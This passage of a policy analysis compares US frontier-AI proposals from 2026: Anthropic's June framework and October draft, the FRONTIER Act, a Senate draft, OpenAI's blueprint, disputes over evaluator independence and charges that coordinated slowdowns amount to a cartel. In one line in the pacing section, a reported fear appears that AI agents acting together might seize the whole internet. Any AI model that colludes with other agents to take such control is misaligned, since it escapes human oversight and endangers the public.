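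A government can weaken this incentive by licensing evaluators and revoking the licenses of careless ones, or by taking the choice of evaluator away from the developer. Anthropic's June framework discussed licensing, public ratings, random assignment of highly rated evaluators to developers, and a common industry fund to pay them. The October draft required only registration, and according to Hashim's article in Transformer, evaluators could certify themselves. Cimino said Anthropic was still considering how to prevent "evaluator shopping". Leaving out the June remedies is the weakest part of the draft, since the company had described both the danger and these remedies four months earlier.

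Sacks has the opposite worry about evaluators. He says METR, the nonprofit that Amodei suggested as an outside evaluator, is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", and he objects to it policing other companies. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) points out that two early investors in Anthropic, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, are also major funders of AI safety groups. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) goes further, claiming that Anthropic and its associates directly control the institutions regulation would depend on. Shared donors and personal ties do not prove control, but they are a legitimate concern about a body that might inspect Anthropic's competitors.

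Bullock fears that evaluators will be lenient with whoever pays them, while Sacks fears that they will be lenient with Anthropic and hard on everyone else. Assigning evaluators at random would address Bullock's concern, but it would not address Sacks's if the same donors funded most of the evaluators. Paying evaluators from a common fund or with government money would do more to address Sacks's concern, as would having a public institute do the testing. But Sacks also opposes a government regulator, which leaves liability and market pressure as his only checks.

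### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House in July. It followed a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. LawAI reports that Trahan decided to support that draft after learning about the hacking capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model.

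The act divides developers into three tiers, all of which start at 10^26 operations:

- Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model and tell the government about serious safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A large developer must also publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor each year. It qualifies if it has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years.
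- A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, must also hire a licensed evaluator, who reports at least every six months on whether its safeguards are adequate.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a startup with no revenue would stay in the lightest tier however much it spent, because the heavier tiers require both revenue and spending. Anthropic's June framework would cover the same startup in full once it spent more than $1 billion a year. The FRONTIER Act is therefore easier on such startups, but Anthropic's proposal is safer if one of them builds a dangerous model.

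Penalties are less favorable to small companies. A developer of any size that fails to publish a required report faces up to $1 million for each day of delay. A 30-day delay could cost up to $30 million, which would be a year's revenue for a startup in the lightest tier but about 0.05 percent of Anthropic's.

The Commerce secretary could suspend a model without first going to court if it posed an imminent risk on the same scale as in Anthropic's draft. A provisional order could last 45 days, and until a final order replaced it, a court could hear only a constitutional challenge. Final orders would last 90 days and could be renewed. For a startup with eight months of cash, 45 days is nearly a fifth of the time it has left. Anthropic would lose about $8 billion in sales over the same period if its whole business depended on the suspended model, although customers could switch to its other models.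 The act would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials would have to give written reasons, which they did not publish in June.

The act lets the Commerce Department raise its thresholds but not lower them. Some objections to the act do not match this text. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz described a critic who feared that a regulator could threaten open models by moving the thresholds. The ban on lowering them protects small developers, but it also means that only Congress could extend the rules to a dangerous model that took less than 10^26 operations to train.

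Mowshowitz worried that if the responsible Commerce official did nothing, nobody could enforce the law. The act does let the US attorney general sue, along with state attorneys general who have opted in. But the same Commerce official has to write the opt-in rules, so an inactive official could still keep the states out.

Preemption is the act's largest concession to industry. It would permanently bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning disclosure, outside audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk. The ban covers AI models in general, but the federal duties begin at 10^26 operations. California could not require safety disclosures from the developer of a model like DeepSeek's R1, which was trained with far less compute, and no federal rule would apply instead. Small developers would therefore be exempt from both new state duties and the federal ones, and states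 could not fill the gaps that a compute threshold is bound to leave.

### The Senate draft and OpenAI's blueprint

Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill. In September Semafor called it the only option with a chance before 2027 and said they might introduce it within a week, but its text is not public. Cruz said it covers catastrophic biological or nuclear threats, which makes it narrower than the other bills because it leaves out hacking. Reuters, cited in Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), reported that negotiators wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models and companies to be able to challenge its decisions in federal court.

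The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes the approach of the blueprint OpenAI published in June as "reverse federalism," in which Congress would copy the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law and then preempt the states. The blueprint would also strengthen CAISI, the federal center that examines AI models, and invest in defenses against biological attacks and hacking. OpenAI would take on few new duties, because companies already have to prepare for the state laws. Its main gain would be that no state could later adopt stricter rules.

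| Proposal | Who must comply | Power to block | Evaluators | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework, June | Over 10^25, and $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending | Several options, including court action | Independent; licensing and random assignment as options | Stay unless the federal law is at least as strong |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Over 10^26; heavier duties in two size tiers | Commerce secretary, for imminent catastrophic risk | Licensed for the largest developers, which hire them | Overridden on disclosure, audits and incident reports |
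| Senate draft | Not public | Yes, with a right to challenge in court | Not public | Not public |
| OpenAI's blueprint, June | As in the three state laws | Not among its main proposals | CAISI, and annual audits as in Illinois | Copied, then overridden |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Over 10^25; size test unconfirmed | Judge only, for imminent catastrophic risk | Registered; developers may pay them | Overridden on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports |

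Anthropic's June framework has the lowest compute threshold and the strictest conditions for preemption. Its October draft makes models harder to block than any other proposal that includes a power to block them. A company that wanted strict rules to burden its rivals would have little reason to weaken the final version. Anthropic may have wanted protection from the government, or a compromise that a Republican Congress would pass. Mowshowitz suspected the first motive, and Cimino's comments about lawmakers who want limits on state regulation support the second.

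### Pacing and the cartel charge

The accusation of a cartel concerns a different set of proposals. In September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued that the leading companies should slow down together so that safety work could keep up. CNA reported that he feared AI agents acting together might seize the whole internet within a year, perhaps within six months. Companies would give outside evaluators desks, access badges and company laptops to prove that they were keeping their promises. Altman committed OpenAI to the same arrangement within a day, according to Townhall.

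A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to limit output or keep prices high. American antitrust law generally forbids such agreements, and good intentions are a weak defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Amodei acknowledged the legal difficulty in his essay, writing that it was "helpful for the U.S. government to mediate or at least enable" talks between the companies. Townhall treats this sentence as the strongest evidence for Sacks's charge, because it shows that Amodei knew the talks would otherwise raise an antitrust problem.

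Involving the government makes the talks more open, but they can still harm customers. Federal regulators themselves kept new airlines out for decades. The effect on competition depends on whether the slowdown also binds the companies trying to catch up.

On September 13 Sacks told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down without asking anyone, in a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). He argued that their companies were a duopoly at the frontier and that the risk of lawsuits already gave them good commercial reasons to be cautious. He wrote that demanding their preferred regulation as a condition of slowing down would look like blackmail. If they did not slow down, he said, people would know that the whole campaign was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season ploy.

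Either company can legally slow down on its own, and Anthropic has since done so to some extent. On November 30, Amodei announced that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. But Sacks also suggested that the two companies agree not to build superintelligence, and antitrust lawyers would worry about an agreement between competitors not to develop a product. Without legal protection, his advice works only if each company acts alone and accepts the risk that the other will not slow down.

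In a shared slowdown, as in a cartel, each member gains by breaking the agreement while the others keep to it. That is why Amodei wants evaluators inside the companies. Since a cartel would have the same reason to use inspectors, an agreement's effect on companies behind the leaders is better evidence than the presence of inspectors of whether it is a slowdown or a cartel.

Amodei's November essay, the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed a speed limit on AI that improves AI. A developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. According to Townhall, the best open models are about four months behind the best closed ones. If followers kept their pace, one 90-day wait would cut that lead to about a month and a second would eliminate it, so the limit would be a poor way for the leading developers to protect their position.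 But followers might slow down too, since they learn partly from what the leaders release.

The critics' arguments conflict over whether the leaders' advantage is growing. Sacks noted that the leaders claim a widening lead because their models now help with the research. Townhall's other article argues that the gap will close unless Washington keeps it open. If the lead is widening, a short wait does the leaders little harm, and a coordinated slowdown deserves more suspicion. If the lead is shrinking, the same wait would mainly help Meta and the Chinese developers. The outcome also depends on whether the law lets followers keep working, and on that point a speed limit written for "much stronger" models would differ from one that applied to everyone above 10^25 operations.

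### Where the bills stood in December 2026

By early December, Congress had passed none of these proposals. Any that do not pass before the current Congress ends in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

Democrats won control of Congress in November, so the next Congress will be more favorable to regulation. According to the Reuters report that Freedom Bunker cites, they plan many AI bills, including Trahan's proposal for independent experts to test leading models, and rules on when AI companies are liable for harm. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, had already filed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Homeland Security secretary order companies to suspend AI products. Michigan's senator-elect, Abdul El-Sayed, campaigned for a cabinet-level agency that could inspect developers and block releases. But President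 Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI down as the work of "negative forces", and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

Sacks now warns less about Anthropic's market position than about what a Democratic government would do with an approval process. He predicts that officials would refuse to clear models until developers dealt with supposed disinformation, as he says they pressed social media companies to do during the pandemic. Exempting startups would not remove this concern about political control, because a government that wanted to influence what AI tells people would start with the most widely used models. Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act both limit the grounds for blocking a model to a short list of physical dangers, which would give some protection against such control.

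Amodei's November outline would give the government more power than the October draft. According to Hot Air's summary, developers would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model, and the government could use an administrative process to block internal training as well as release. Such a bill would address much of Calvin's objection, but it would also create the federal approval process that Sacks has opposed since August.
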